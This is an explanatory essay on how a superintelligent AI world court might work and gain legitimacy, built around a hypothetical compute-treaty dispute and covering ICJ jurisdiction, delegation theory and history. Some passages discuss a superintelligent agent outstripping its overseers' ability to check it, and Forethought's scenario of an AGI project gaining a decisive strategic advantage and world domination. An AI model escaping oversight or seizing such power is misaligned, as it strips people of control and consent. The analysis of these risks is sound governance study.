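# A world court run by a superintelligent AI: how it would work and whether it could be legitimate

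## What an AI world court would be and where the idea comes from

An AI world court is a proposed international body in which an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human judge would decide disputes between states. Its nearest counterpart today is the International Court of Justice in The Hague, where fifteen human judges hear cases between governments over borders, treaties or the use of force. No government has published a full design for an AI court, and the writing on the subject consists of a few essays, a short foresight paper and some political theory, so any account of how the court would work is partly reconstruction.

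An AI world court would need a kind of system called superintelligence. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) uses the word for general AI that greatly outstrips the cognitive capacities of humans. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) sets a higher standard, requiring the system to substantially exceed any human or human institution across a broad range of the matters that governing involves. The comparison with institutions matters for a court because judges rely on clerks, expert witnesses and opposing lawyers who look for each other's mistakes. A machine that outperformed the best single judge might still do worse than all of those people together.

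The court would adjudicate, which means applying existing rules to the facts of a dispute. Making and enforcing rules are separate jobs, done within a country by parliament and the police. Between countries, states write most of the rules themselves, by treaty, and there is no world police. Dubai Future Foundation's *Humanity Court* (2023) combines all three jobs. It starts with AI that helps settle international disputes or automates the judgments outright, then adds supranational institutions with the power to enact and enforce new laws. The benefits it lists are quicker and cheaper cases and, because countries would share common laws, cheaper cross-border trade. But common laws come from legislation, and they would lower the cost of trade whether the judges were human or AI. A body with all of these powers would be a government as well as a court, and justifying it would take more than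 a good argument for an impartial judge.

### The compute treaty case

To illustrate the separation, suppose that a group of states has signed a treaty limiting the computing power, or "compute", used to train AI models. Engineers measure compute by counting arithmetic operations, and the treaty forbids any single training run of more than 10²⁷ operations. State A accuses State B of training a model above the limit. It asks the court to find that B broke the treaty and, as a remedy, to order B to stop using the model and open its data centre to inspectors.

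A's evidence all comes from outside the building: satellite pictures, chip sales and electricity use. A concludes from it that B ran a million chips for 100 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at about 40 per cent of capacity. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations, three and a half times the limit.

B does not deny that the chips exist or that they ran, but says half of them were serving customers of its older models. It says the other half trained two separate models, each with about 0.86 × 10²⁷ operations, which is under the limit. A replies that B merged the two models afterwards, so the two runs were really one.

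The court therefore has to decide a question of fact, what the chips were doing, and a question of law, when two linked runs count as a single run. B could be telling the whole truth about its chips and still lose if the runs count as one, because together they come to about 1.7 × 10²⁷. If the treaty never defined "single training run", no amount of evidence about the data centre can settle the legal question, so someone has to choose a reading, and that choice decides the case.

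### Three versions of the court

What happens after the court has reached its view depends on which kind of court the states have built.

An advisory court would tell A and B what it thinks the facts are and how it reads the treaty, and leave the decision to governments. B could reject the opinion without breaking any duty to the court, though other parties to the treaty would presumably treat a finding against B as a reason to act against it.

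A binding court would have jurisdiction over states that had consented to it, meaning it could hear their cases and bind them to the result. If B had consented, it would be legally obliged to stop using the model. But the court could only issue the judgment, and compliance would depend on B and on any pressure other states chose to apply.

An enforcing court would carry out its own rulings. It might control a switch in B's data centre, or direct the treaty's members to cut off B's supply of chips. Besides good judgment, this court would need power over things inside a state's territory, and that power could turn it into something closer to a world government.

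A domestic case gives some support for thinking that an advisory court is the safe choice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that they were warned about its limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. Rost thinks that this limit holds while the gap in ability is modest, because the human judge can still form an independent view. It is much less clear that it would hold with a superintelligence. A foreign minister who could not check the court's opinion, and who knew that the system was usually right, would struggle to explain to colleagues why the government should depart from it. An advisory court might then bind governments in practice without anybody having agreed that it should.

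### Rost's five conditions

The most exact definition of anything like this court is Rost's. He heads an organisation that studies how people could govern AI systems much more capable than themselves, and he calls the arrangement "bounded superintelligent authority". He does not propose building one. He wants a definition precise enough to test, and an arrangement falls under it only if it meets all five of these conditions:

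1. An AI system with the superior abilities described above holds a defined role inside a structure that has several levels of government.
2. A constitution confines its authority to a specified domain. Rost's examples are resolving coordination failures (situations in which everyone loses because each state acts alone), monitoring risks to human survival, and verifying that states comply with a treaty.
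3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything that they have not explicitly delegated.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role, through mechanisms that the constitution lays down.
5. The arrangement must go back for reauthorisation at regular intervals.

This definition covers a kind of authority, and a court is only one of the bodies that could satisfy it. In the compute treaty case, the finding on whether B complied clearly falls within treaty compliance. The remedy goes further because it determines what B must now do. The fifth condition is also stricter than anything states ask of the court in The Hague, whose judges serve nine-year terms but whose existence never comes up for renewal.

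Rost's definition assumes a single AI system, though he allows that several systems checking one another would change the analysis. It also assumes that the system is minimally aligned, meaning that it at least tries to carry out its mandate and has no project of its own. If engineers cannot secure that much, he writes, the question of how to govern the system is moot. Assuming alignment is generous, and it makes his conclusions stronger, because he still finds structural failures on four of his six tests.

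The definition explicitly excludes world government, since the lower levels keep nearly all their functions. An AI world court is even further from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, lists two powers such an agency would have. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A court that meets Rost's fourth condition lacks the first power because human institutions may dissolve it. A court that rules on borders does have some of the second power, because it allocates territory, but it does so when states bring it a dispute and under rules it did not write. A singleton could redraw borders on its own initiative.

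Rost says that no established literature directly addresses a limited governing role of this sort for a superintelligence. He finds related theories of legitimacy, delegation to expert bodies, the division of power between levels of government, rule by the wise, and the control of AI systems, but argues that they all assume, without saying so, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. No established literature directly addresses an AI world court either. People have long written about machines that settle disputes or run states, but mostly as a hope or a warning, and seldom in enough detail to show who would appoint the machine or what would happen if it made a mistake.

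### Where the idea comes from

People hoped to settle disputes by calculation long before computers existed. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, a German philosopher and mathematician trained as a lawyer, imagined that people who disagreed could say "Let us calculate" and see who was right. MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive, dates the line to 1685 and connects it with his *calculus ratiocinator*, a method of reasoning in symbols that resembles modern formal logic. His drafts towards such a logic stayed unpublished until 1859.

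The compute treaty case shows both the appeal and the limits of this. Part of the dispute is arithmetic, and once the parties agree on the number of chips, their speed, their workload and the number of days, anyone can multiply. But A and B disagree about what to put into the calculation and what the treaty means by a run.

The idea of a machine in charge of public affairs reached newspapers almost as soon as there were computers. In October 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, the founding book of the science of control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, reviewed it in the French daily *Le Monde* under a headline about the coming "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, a history of the article, notes that hardly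 any machine in the world then deserved to be called a computer, and certainly none in France. Dubarle still judged the new machines probably more important than nuclear energy and the atomic bomb (French text reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre, *Règne machinal*, 2021).

Dubarle reasoned that a machine could collect information, for example on production and markets, combine it with what we know of average human psychology, and work out how a situation would most probably develop. Human affairs can be predicted only in probabilities, but the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns already worked with those. He thought a machine could also choose the best move, since a machine could play chess and John von Neumann's theory of games let one treat politics as a very large game with incomplete rules. Such a machine might then cover all political decisions, whether in a world of many states or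 under one government for the whole planet, which seemed to him much simpler. It would make the state the best-informed player in every part of the game, able to offer everyone else a choice between ruin and co-operation with its plan, without needing violence.

Dubarle was describing a planner that plays to win, whereas a court is supposed to stay out of the game. His worry about stability is closer to the subject. The rules of human affairs change while people play, partly because people react to the last result. His example was the American election of 1948, which the Gallup poll had just got wrong. He saw only two ways to make such a game stable. Either the mass of players stays ignorant and a skilled player exploits them, or the players have enough goodwill to hand their decisions to one or a few participants with arbitrary privileges. The second arrangement, described more kindly, is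 consent to a court, but Dubarle feared a world state that would make Hobbes's *Leviathan*, the all-powerful sovereign of seventeenth-century political theory, look like a pleasant joke. He did not press the point for long. Triclot recounts that by September 1950 Dubarle was writing that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) that Dubarle's machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He thought the real danger was that some person or group would use it to increase their hold over everyone else. His reassurance about crudeness does not extend to a superintelligence, which by definition is not crude, but the danger of people misusing the machine remains however capable it is. If the engineers who maintain an AI world court work for State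 A, State B has a reason to distrust its rulings even if the system is flawless.

The second part concerns responsibility. Wiener wrote that a machine that cannot learn will take its instructions literally, so nobody should let it decide anything before examining the principles it acts on. A machine that can learn need not decide as we would, or in a way we could accept. In both cases, the person who hands over the decision remains responsible for it. He added that bureaus, armies and corporations are also machines, with people for parts, which is a reason not to prefer human courts too readily. But by his argument, a government could not escape responsibility for an unpopular ruling by saying that the computer made it.

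Recent versions of the idea are more optimistic. In *Rational Conflict Resolution Despite Ourselves*, Knotts (2026) hopes that a truly effective version of the United Nations will one day bring territorial disputes, border incursions and the division of resources before a very advanced AI. The parties would supply the relevant facts and agree in advance to accept the decision. Knotts, the founder of a small American non-profit, thinks this is decades, possibly centuries, away and insists that engineers must from now on train AI to advise humanity, never to rule it, and to have nothing like an ego.

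His essay confuses two of the courts described above. A client may refuse a counsellor's advice, but parties who have promised to accept a decision have gone to a judge. The promise may be a good idea (states already make it when they go to arbitration, as Knotts says), but it is the step that needs defending, and the word "counsellor" makes it seem less significant than it is. Supplying the relevant facts is also harder than the essay's phrase suggests. In the compute treaty case, those facts are in B's data centre, and B's account of them is half of what the parties are fighting about.

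### What attracts people to it

Knotts puts impartiality first, picturing a referee free of the passions and self-interest that distort human judgment. Impartiality is a particular concern in disputes between states because every human judge is a citizen of some country. The International Court of Justice partly acknowledges this in its rules, which let a state with no judge of its nationality on the bench appoint one for the case. An AI system has no citizenship and no prospect of a government job at home when its term ends, but its maker has a nationality. The builders would therefore have to keep national interest out of the system and then demonstrate to a suspicious B that they had done so.

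Speed may be the better argument. Dubai Future Foundation imagines a court that takes in evidence and argument in real time. International cases commonly last for years, but the training run in the compute treaty case took 100 days. A human court would very likely rule long after B had trained, used and perhaps replaced the model, while a court that ruled within a week could stop the run halfway.

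An AI court could also read far more evidence than human judges can. BRINK's *Could Artificial Intelligence Prevent Future Wars?*, an article on mediation, says that opposing parties often hold unequal information, which unbalances a mediator's view of the dispute. AI that reads widely and fast could give both sides a fuller picture. The article claims only that this would make the start of negotiations fairer, and that limited claim seems right. Reading everything is a great advantage when the documents are available. If B refuses to hand over the logs of its training runs, a superintelligent court may infer more from satellite pictures than a human court would, but it would still have to infer what the logs contain.

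An AI world court also has a larger attraction than these practical ones. Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence would make catastrophic failures of co-operation between states more likely. Developers could race one another and skimp on safety, or somebody could discover a weapon that is cheap to build and able to destroy humanity, and preventing that might take novel and extreme forms of agreement and surveillance. They conclude that the world should put more into mechanisms for solving such problems. They do not suggest an AI judge, but agreements that demanding would produce technical, urgent disputes full of mutual suspicion, much like the one between A and B, and people could understandably want a very fast and very clever neutral judge to decide them.

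### Legitimacy, delegation and accountability

These are all reasons to expect good decisions, but they don't explain why B should have to obey. B has to obey only if the court has legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions. Legitimacy is a moral standing that doesn't depend on popularity or force. B might comply with a ruling because it fears sanctions, even if the court had no right to give the order.

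Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among states or the public, that an institution has this right. Surveys and experiments can measure it, but it can differ from actual legitimacy, since people may revere a court that lacks proper authority or despise one that has it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that people recognise an authority when its decisions appear reasoned, authored and answerable. On this account, a system that cannot explain its decisions looks arbitrary even when they are correct. The need for decisions to appear authored is a particular difficulty for an AI world court. Much of the court's appeal is that its rulings come from nobody with a stake in the matter, but the paper warns that power without recognisable authors turns into governance by no one.

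Unelected bodies usually acquire authority through delegation. Those who hold the power to decide transfer some of it to an agent who acts for them, as parliaments have done with central banks. Rost draws on political science to explain that delegation works because the people who delegate can watch the agent, judge its performance and take the power back. He thinks a superintelligent agent could reverse this relationship, because it would understand the states that appointed it far better than they understood it.

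Accountability keeps an institution honest when it exercises delegated power. Rost follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into transparency (others can see what the institution did and why), answerability (it must justify itself to a suitable forum) and sanctionability (poor conduct has consequences). Central banks, for example, publish minutes, their governors testify before legislatures, and politicians can decline to reappoint them. In a human institution these checks work separately, so a secretive bank may still have to answer to a well-informed committee.

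B's lawyers would want to know who sits on the AI world court's committee. If they believe the court misread "single training run", they need a forum that can demand an explanation, understand it, and act if it is inadequate. The states that signed the treaty could serve as that forum, but they include both A and B.

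## How the court would get its mandate

A state cannot take another state to an international court unless the other state has agreed to let that court judge it. Domestic courts don't need the defendant's consent. An AI world court that could bind states would therefore need either the consent of governments or the backing of someone powerful enough to impose it without their consent.

### How the International Court of Justice gets its cases

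Governments accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in three main ways. Two states with an existing dispute can sign a special agreement to send it to the Court, as Burkina Faso and Niger did over the course of their border. States can also agree in a treaty clause that later disputes about the treaty will go to the Court. South Africa used such a clause in the 1948 Genocide Convention to bring its case against Israel over Gaza. Finally, a state can deposit a standing declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs the ICJ. This makes the Court's jurisdiction compulsory for that state, so any other state that has made the same promise may sue it.

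Iceland deposited such a declaration in February 2026, which brought the total to 75, according to *International Law in Brief*, a newsletter of the American Society of International Law. All 193 members of the United Nations are parties to the Statute, so about three in five have no such declaration in force. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has one. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* marks those of France and the United States as ended and has no entry for China or Russia. It also marks those of Israel, South Africa, Brazil, Turkey and Colombia as ended.

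Several of these governments left because of a particular case. France withdrew in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States gave notice in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it for supporting the Contra rebels. Colombia ended its acceptance on 5 December 2001, with immediate effect, and Nicaragua filed a case about islands and sea borders the next day.

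The figure of 75 also overstates the system's reach, because a state can attach conditions and still count. Australia's declaration excludes disputes about maritime boundaries. Canada rewrote its declaration in August 2023 to require at least six months' written notice before a state sues it. Penny, in *Compulsory in Name Only* (2026), counts this change as part of an effective withdrawal. Germany narrowed its declaration in October 2025. Marquardt, in *Necessitated Negotiations* (2026), attributes that to the case Nicaragua had brought against Germany over Gaza, and thinks the government is shying away from international law "for reasons of expediency". If B had a condition like Canada's, A would have to wait at least six months after giving notice before it could file, which is longer than the 100-day training run in the compute treaty case.

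A state without any of these grounds can still file a case and hope the other side consents. Vanuatu tried this against France in 2026 over two uninhabited volcanic islands. The Court sent the claim to France and will do nothing more unless France consents, as Reuters reported in *Vanuatu Tries to Raise Island Dispute with France to Top UN Court*. Mali's case accusing Algeria of aggression also stalled for lack of consent, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025). France did consent to a case Djibouti filed this way in 2006, but a state accused of secretly training a forbidden model would have much less reason to agree.

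### Legal routes to an AI judge

Arbitration would be the easiest way to make an AI system a judge. Two states sign an agreement that names the arbitrators, sets the question and the procedure, and commits both states to accept the result. Because the states choose the arbitrators, they could probably choose an AI system if both wanted one. Arbitration is also in regular use. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), an office in The Hague that provides staff and hearing rooms, administered 251 cases in 2025, including 53 new ones, though not all were between states.

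But if A and B wait until a dispute has begun to sign an arbitration agreement, A needs B's consent at a time when B may be unwilling to give it. The award would also bind only A and B. If the AI arbitrator decided that two merged runs count as one, the treaty's other members could still interpret "single training run" differently.

Amending the ICJ Statute would be the most ambitious route and the hardest. Article 2 says that judges must be "persons of high moral character" who either have the qualifications that "their respective countries" require for the highest judicial offices or are "jurisconsults of recognized competence in international law". It is hard to read this text as including an AI system, even if one someday knew more international law than any jurisconsult. Lawyers treat companies as persons for some purposes, but a company could not sit on a supreme court. Article 3 adds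 that no two judges may be nationals of the same state, which makes little sense for a candidate without a nationality.

States would have to amend the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which they have never done. Article 69 requires the same procedure as for amending the UN Charter. Two thirds of the General Assembly must adopt the amendment, and two thirds of the UN's members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. With 193 members, that means 129 ratifications, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States could each block the change alone.

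An amendment would only make an AI system eligible. To be elected, it would still need an absolute majority in both the Assembly and the Security Council, and a candidate can win one without the other. *The 2026 ICJ Election* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that in the election of 3 November 2026, the sitting Kenyan judge Phoebe Okowa won 117 votes in the Assembly's first round, which was enough, but only 6 of 15 in the Council, two short. An Ecuadorian candidate won enough votes in the Council (9) but too few in the Assembly (73). Even if an AI system were elected, it would hold one of fifteen seats on a court that still could not hear A's case without B's consent.

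The Court could use AI under Article 50 without any amendment to its Statute. The article lets it entrust an inquiry or an expert opinion to any individual, body or "other organization" it selects. The ICJ could commission an institute that runs an AI system to estimate how much computing B had done, while human judges decided what the treaty meant. The AI's role would be advisory and confined to the facts, but, as already described, the judges might be unable to seriously dispute its estimate.

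A new treaty suits the compute case best, and the obvious choice is the compute treaty itself. Its drafters could give an AI court jurisdiction over every dispute about the limit, so that any state joining the treaty also accepted the court. B would then have consented before anybody accused it of anything, and before it knew whether it would sue more often than defend. The same reading of "single training run" would bind every member. The drafters could also stop B from escaping a case by leaving the treaty partway through. The treaty of the International Criminal Court, for example, delays every withdrawal by a year, as the United Nations' notice on *Tajikistan* (2026) confirms. That is more than three times as long as B's training run.

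This route is weak because a treaty binds only the states that join it. A state that meant to train enormous models would have a good reason to stay out, and the court could do nothing about it.

The history of international courts gives a second reason for caution. In *Mythic Courts* (2020), Alvarez, a law professor at New York University, recalls that delegates to the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 hoped for a permanent world court. They got only the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which he says was neither permanent nor a court. But he thinks they understood that a court worth building needs considerable agreement on the law it will apply, which people who propose new global courts now forget. He doubts that elite judges can fill the gaps as they go along. His point applies almost unchanged to an AI judge. If the members cannot agree on what counts as a single training run, a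 superintelligence would give them an answer, but not one they had agreed to. They would do better to use the negotiation to define the term and leave the court less to invent.

### Agents, trustees and a judge whom no state appoints

Consent to a treaty doesn't settle how much control the states should keep over the court. Theories of delegation call the states principals. If the court is their agent, it should do roughly what they want, and they can correct it by shortening terms, cutting budgets or appointing somebody else. The political scientist Karen Alter argued in *Agents or Trustees?* (2008) that international judges are better understood as trustees. On her account, states choose trustees for their reputation and professional standards, give them authority to use their own best judgment, and have them act for a beneficiary that may not be the states themselves. People appoint a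 trustee so that others will believe the decision was independent, so a trustee who always did what the principals wanted would be useless to them.

Two pairs of American law professors argued in 2005 about which kind of international tribunal works. In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, Eric Posner and John Yoo favoured dependent tribunals, where the disputing governments pick the judges for each case and need not pick them again. Such judges can help two states settle by finding facts and clarifying the law, and they have good reason to make rulings both governments can accept. Independent judges with fixed terms may follow their own ideals or the interests of outsiders. Posner and Yoo expected states to ignore or abandon a tribunal that did this, and they found little sign that independence helped when they compared tribunals.

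Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter disputed the comparison in their reply, *Why States Create International Tribunals*. They pointed out that states had kept creating independent tribunals, which would be hard to explain if such tribunals harmed them. States do so, they argued, because submitting to a judge they cannot control makes their promises more believable and gets them more believable promises from others in return. But the independence they had in mind was limited, because states draft narrow mandates and apply political pressure, and judges have to persuade other lawyers that their rulings follow from the law.

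On Posner and Yoo's view, a permanent AI judge that no state appoints is close to the worst design available, because it would have no hope of reappointment and nothing to lose by a ruling that both governments in a dispute hated. States could try to regain control by choosing a different AI system for every case, but that would put more pressure on the companies that make the systems than on the judge. A human arbitrator who wants more work has to please both sides and has a reputation to protect. An AI system may not care whether it is chosen again, but its maker would, and could adjust the next version to suit the governments that pay for it.

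Helfer and Slaughter's view is more favorable to an AI court, and it fits the compute treaty better. Members other than A and B hold back their own training because they expect the court to hold B to the limit. An arbitrator who looked for a result that both A and B could tolerate might give up the enforcement those members had relied on, so they need a judge whom neither party can pressure.

An AI judge may lack the limits that make this independence safe in human judges. Human judges want the respect of their profession, they notice when governments are angry, and other lawyers can tell when their arguments are bad. Engineers might train an AI system to respond to criticism in a similar way, but states might not be able to tell whether it really did. Rost worries that when an agent is far more capable than its principals, it understands them better than they understand it. Neither side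 of the 2005 debate had evidence about a judge like this, so their disagreement can't settle the question. It does suggest that freedom from state control isn't enough to recommend such a judge.

A judge whom nobody elected might be justified as a kind of trustee. Rost considers a related theory, on which public authority rests on a duty to act in people's interests, as a guardian's authority over a child does. He finds that it accommodates a governing AI more easily than the other theories he surveys, because people need not have chosen their guardian. They must still be able to revoke the arrangement. For the compute treaty, this probably means that the members acting together could end the court's mandate, but A or B alone could not. If a losing party could end the mandate on its own, the court would lose the independence that the others wanted.

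### A mandate that nobody voted for

All of this assumes that states are still in a position to negotiate. *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) considers a future in which most of them are not. The note is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, might become a world government without anybody having decided to create one. Such a project could set up a court over everyone else without needing their consent.

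The argument assumes that engineers can align AGI, meaning they can make it reliably follow the aims they give it. The project building the AGI then has to choose those aims, usually by writing a constitution or specification. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say on what unclear passages mean and whether to change the document. By default, the board would then control the AGI and whatever the AGI went on to build.

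The second half depends on an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. If the explosion is large enough and nobody checks the project in time, the project gains what the note calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. In the note's examples, the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could then choose whether to hand power back to others.

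How likely an AI project is to become a world government depends on who runs it, how fast the intelligence explosion goes, how long it lasts and how little the project needs outsiders. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become one, because its own state can monitor it and take it over by force. A government project has no state above it, but foreign states could threaten war or withhold the parts needed to make chips until they got access to the model. Those threats would work less well against a group of governments, which would have more military power, might contain the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer adversaries.

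That last step is in tension with the recommendations. Forethought wants governments to lead the project, since company structures were never designed for political power and a company's AGI might end up obeying its chief executive. It wants several governments involved so that if one turns authoritarian, the others can resist. This would make a world government less likely to be a dictatorship but, by the note's own reasoning, more likely to come about. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely a single state would otherwise be to take over, and the note gives no estimate.

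The note also proposes that the arrangement be interim. The members would commit to renegotiating it after a set number of years, as the members of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, once did, and by then they would have AGI to help them. This is sensible, because nobody knows how to design a government for such a world. But Intelsat's founders never had the means to disarm everyone who wanted to renegotiate. A less comfortable precedent is the League of Nations' mandate system, which put former colonies under foreign administrators as a temporary trust. South Africa received what is now Namibia on those terms in 1920, and Namibia became independent only in 1990. An interim arrangement needs a rule for what happens if the talks fail, and somebody outside the board who can enforce it.

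Each country in the coalition would receive a share of votes related to its size, and the shares would then be frozen. Freezing them avoids rewarding whichever country's population grew fastest, as one vote per person would. After AGI, a country might grow very fast by creating digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and having robots raise the children. Shares are tied to size because one vote per country would give a person in a country of three million more than a hundred times the voting power of an American. Forethought admits that frozen shares could end up far out of proportion to the populations they were meant to represent.

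### Would a coalition of democracies be enough?

The most contentious proposal is to govern the project through a coalition of democratic countries and leave the rest of the world without a vote. Forethought's practical reason is that the United States would probably refuse to share power with everybody and might then go ahead alone. It also argues that leaving the rest out gives up surprisingly little, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is only about a tenfold one.

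The arithmetic is slightly loose because the starting point shifts. Going from a hundred million people to eight billion is a factor of 80, or nearly two orders of magnitude. Correcting this doesn't change the conclusion, which depends on counting in orders of magnitude. If we count people instead, the step from one ruler to a hundred million adds about a hundred million people, and the step from there to everyone adds 7.9 billion, 79 times as many.

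The right count depends on its purpose. Forethought is asking how many moral viewpoints would shape the long-term future, and each extra million people probably adds less to that than the last, since many of them share opinions already present. But the coalition would leave out whole countries rather than a random sample of people, so it might barely include their religions and legal traditions.

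Counting people in orders of magnitude seems the wrong way to decide whether a court has the right to judge someone. Suppose the coalition's court orders B, which is outside the coalition, to shut down a model. If nobody consulted B's citizens, they have a complaint, and it doesn't shrink because the coalition consulted 800 million other people. The note adds that most beings with moral status, including animals, digital minds and people not yet born, would go unrepresented under either plan. That may be true, and it is a reason to worry about them too, but it doesn't justify leaving out people who are alive and able to vote.

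The note's last argument is that including everyone might raise the risk of authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. This is a real concern if the alternative is a world parliament with power over a superintelligence, but it is much weaker as an argument about who may be ruled from abroad. People who like strong leaders generally want one from their own country, and this preference does not mean they have given up their claim against being governed by foreigners.

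Excluded peoples would also have historical reasons to distrust the court. Alvarez says that global courts have to overcome the suspicion left by international law's colonial past, and he criticises recent proposals for assuming that what works for Europe works for the world. A court run by a club of rich democracies, with authority over countries that had no part in founding it, would confirm that suspicion. Forethought partly anticipates this problem. It wants outsiders to receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, if only because frightened states might steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack. A court that could rule against the project would be one such assurance if it were independent, but it would add very little to the project's own promises if the project had created it and could switch it off.

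The note claims much less than this discussion might suggest. It is described as work in progress, from a line of research its author does not currently plan to pursue, and its implications as weakly held. It claims only that the possibility of a world government counts in favour of these features, and leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it. It also says that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be. The note is persuasive as a warning that the order of events matters. If states want a court that rests on their consent, they have to agree on it while that consent still counts.

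### Can a government consent for its people?

Suppose they do agree in time and B's government signs. The treaty then legally binds the state of B, including later governments that dislike it. Cambodia accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction in September 1957, for ten years and after that until it gives notice to end it. Since then the country has become a republic, endured the Khmer Rouge, lived under Vietnamese occupation and restored its king. The United Nations still lists the declaration as in force, although most Cambodians alive today were born after it was made.

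The legal rule makes sense because state A would get nothing from state B's signature if every election or coup in B cancelled it, and B's citizens benefit from being able to rely on A. But the rule only establishes what other states may expect of B. It doesn't show that B's people have accepted the court in any sense that matters morally, and if B is a dictatorship, it is hard to see how they could have.

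Whether a government's signature gives the court enough of a mandate depends on what the court decides. An order to stop using an AI model mainly affects a government and a few companies, and governments often restrict companies by treaty. A ruling on a border can change which country a family lives in. A government's signature therefore seems a reasonable basis for an AI court that checks compliance with the compute treaty, at least where the government answers to voters. It seems a weak basis for a court with power over territory, and it would be natural to ask for a referendum in the affected region.

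Later generations cannot vote in a referendum held before they were born. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that every law should lapse after 19 years. Rost's condition that a governing AI must be reauthorised regularly is a milder version of this idea. States already put time limits on consent. Denmark's 1956 declaration, for example, runs for five years at a time and renews automatically unless Denmark gives six months' notice. Under a rule like that, a generation that does nothing keeps the court it inherited, whereas under Rost's condition the court ends unless governments act to keep it.

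Rost's version takes the living more seriously, and silence is poor evidence of consent to a judge that may be far more capable than anyone overseeing it. But that version would give B an incentive to drag out its case until the mandate expired, so the treaty would need to let the court finish cases it had already begun.

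## Who would build the court and which rules it would apply

Several groups shape a judge of the International Court of Justice. Universities and years of legal work educate her, governments nominate and elect her, and states write the treaties she applies. A government that votes for a judge can't change what she learned as a student. One team of engineers could train an AI judge, select it and write the rules it applies, and could do much of this in the same process.

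Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the training of an AI model with judging. Engineers first train the model on a very large body of text, in which it finds statistical patterns. They then finetune it. People or other AI models assess its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Caputo likens the training data to precedent, since both supply past patterns that a decision-maker extends to a new case. On this comparison, choosing the text is like educating the judge, writing the instructions for those assessments comes close to writing law, and deciding which trained version to release is like appointing the judge.

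Caputo limits his comparison to countries where earlier decisions bind later courts. A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the states in that case, although the court usually follows its earlier reasoning. If engineers trained an AI court on old judgments, they might give those judgments more force than the law does, without any state agreeing to it.

The builders would have to choose whether the court applies existing international law, a constitution written for the system, the preferences of humanity, or the system's own moral judgment.

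### Existing international law

A court applying existing international law would find the rules that cover a dispute and apply them. It would draw on treaties, custom (what states generally do because they regard it as law) and general legal principles, with past judgments and scholarship as aids. A related design is "treaty-following AI", which Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed in 2025. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes it as an AI agent that follows its owner's instructions but refuses any action that would violate a chosen treaty, and that spends computing time on the legal question before it acts. A court would apply the same reasoning to the conduct of others. *Mind The Gap* notes that the design assumes an AI system can reflect on law and reach a decision. A superintelligence could plausibly do this, but that ability doesn't help when the treaty doesn't address the question.

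In the compute treaty case, nobody defined "single training run". Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, courts must read words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The ordinary meaning supports B, because two runs with separate starts and finishes look like two runs, but the treaty's purpose supports A, because a limit that anyone can escape by training in halves and merging the results hardly limits anything. B could also cite the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the world court of the time said that restrictions on a state's independence should not be presumed. A superintelligence might make these arguments better than any lawyer, but the Convention gives no formula for weighing them.

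Treaties can also conflict. Suppose state C never joined the compute treaty, and B had promised it a model that takes more than 10²⁷ operations to train. Under the Vienna Convention, the compute treaty governs B's relations with A, and the other agreement governs its relations with C. B therefore has incompatible obligations to A and C. The court can tell B which obligation each course of action would breach, but even a superintelligent court cannot find a way to meet both.

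Human judges have sometimes admitted that the law doesn't settle a question. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that it could not conclude definitively whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. An AI court could likewise admit that the law doesn't settle the question of the training run, but B would presumably keep using its model.

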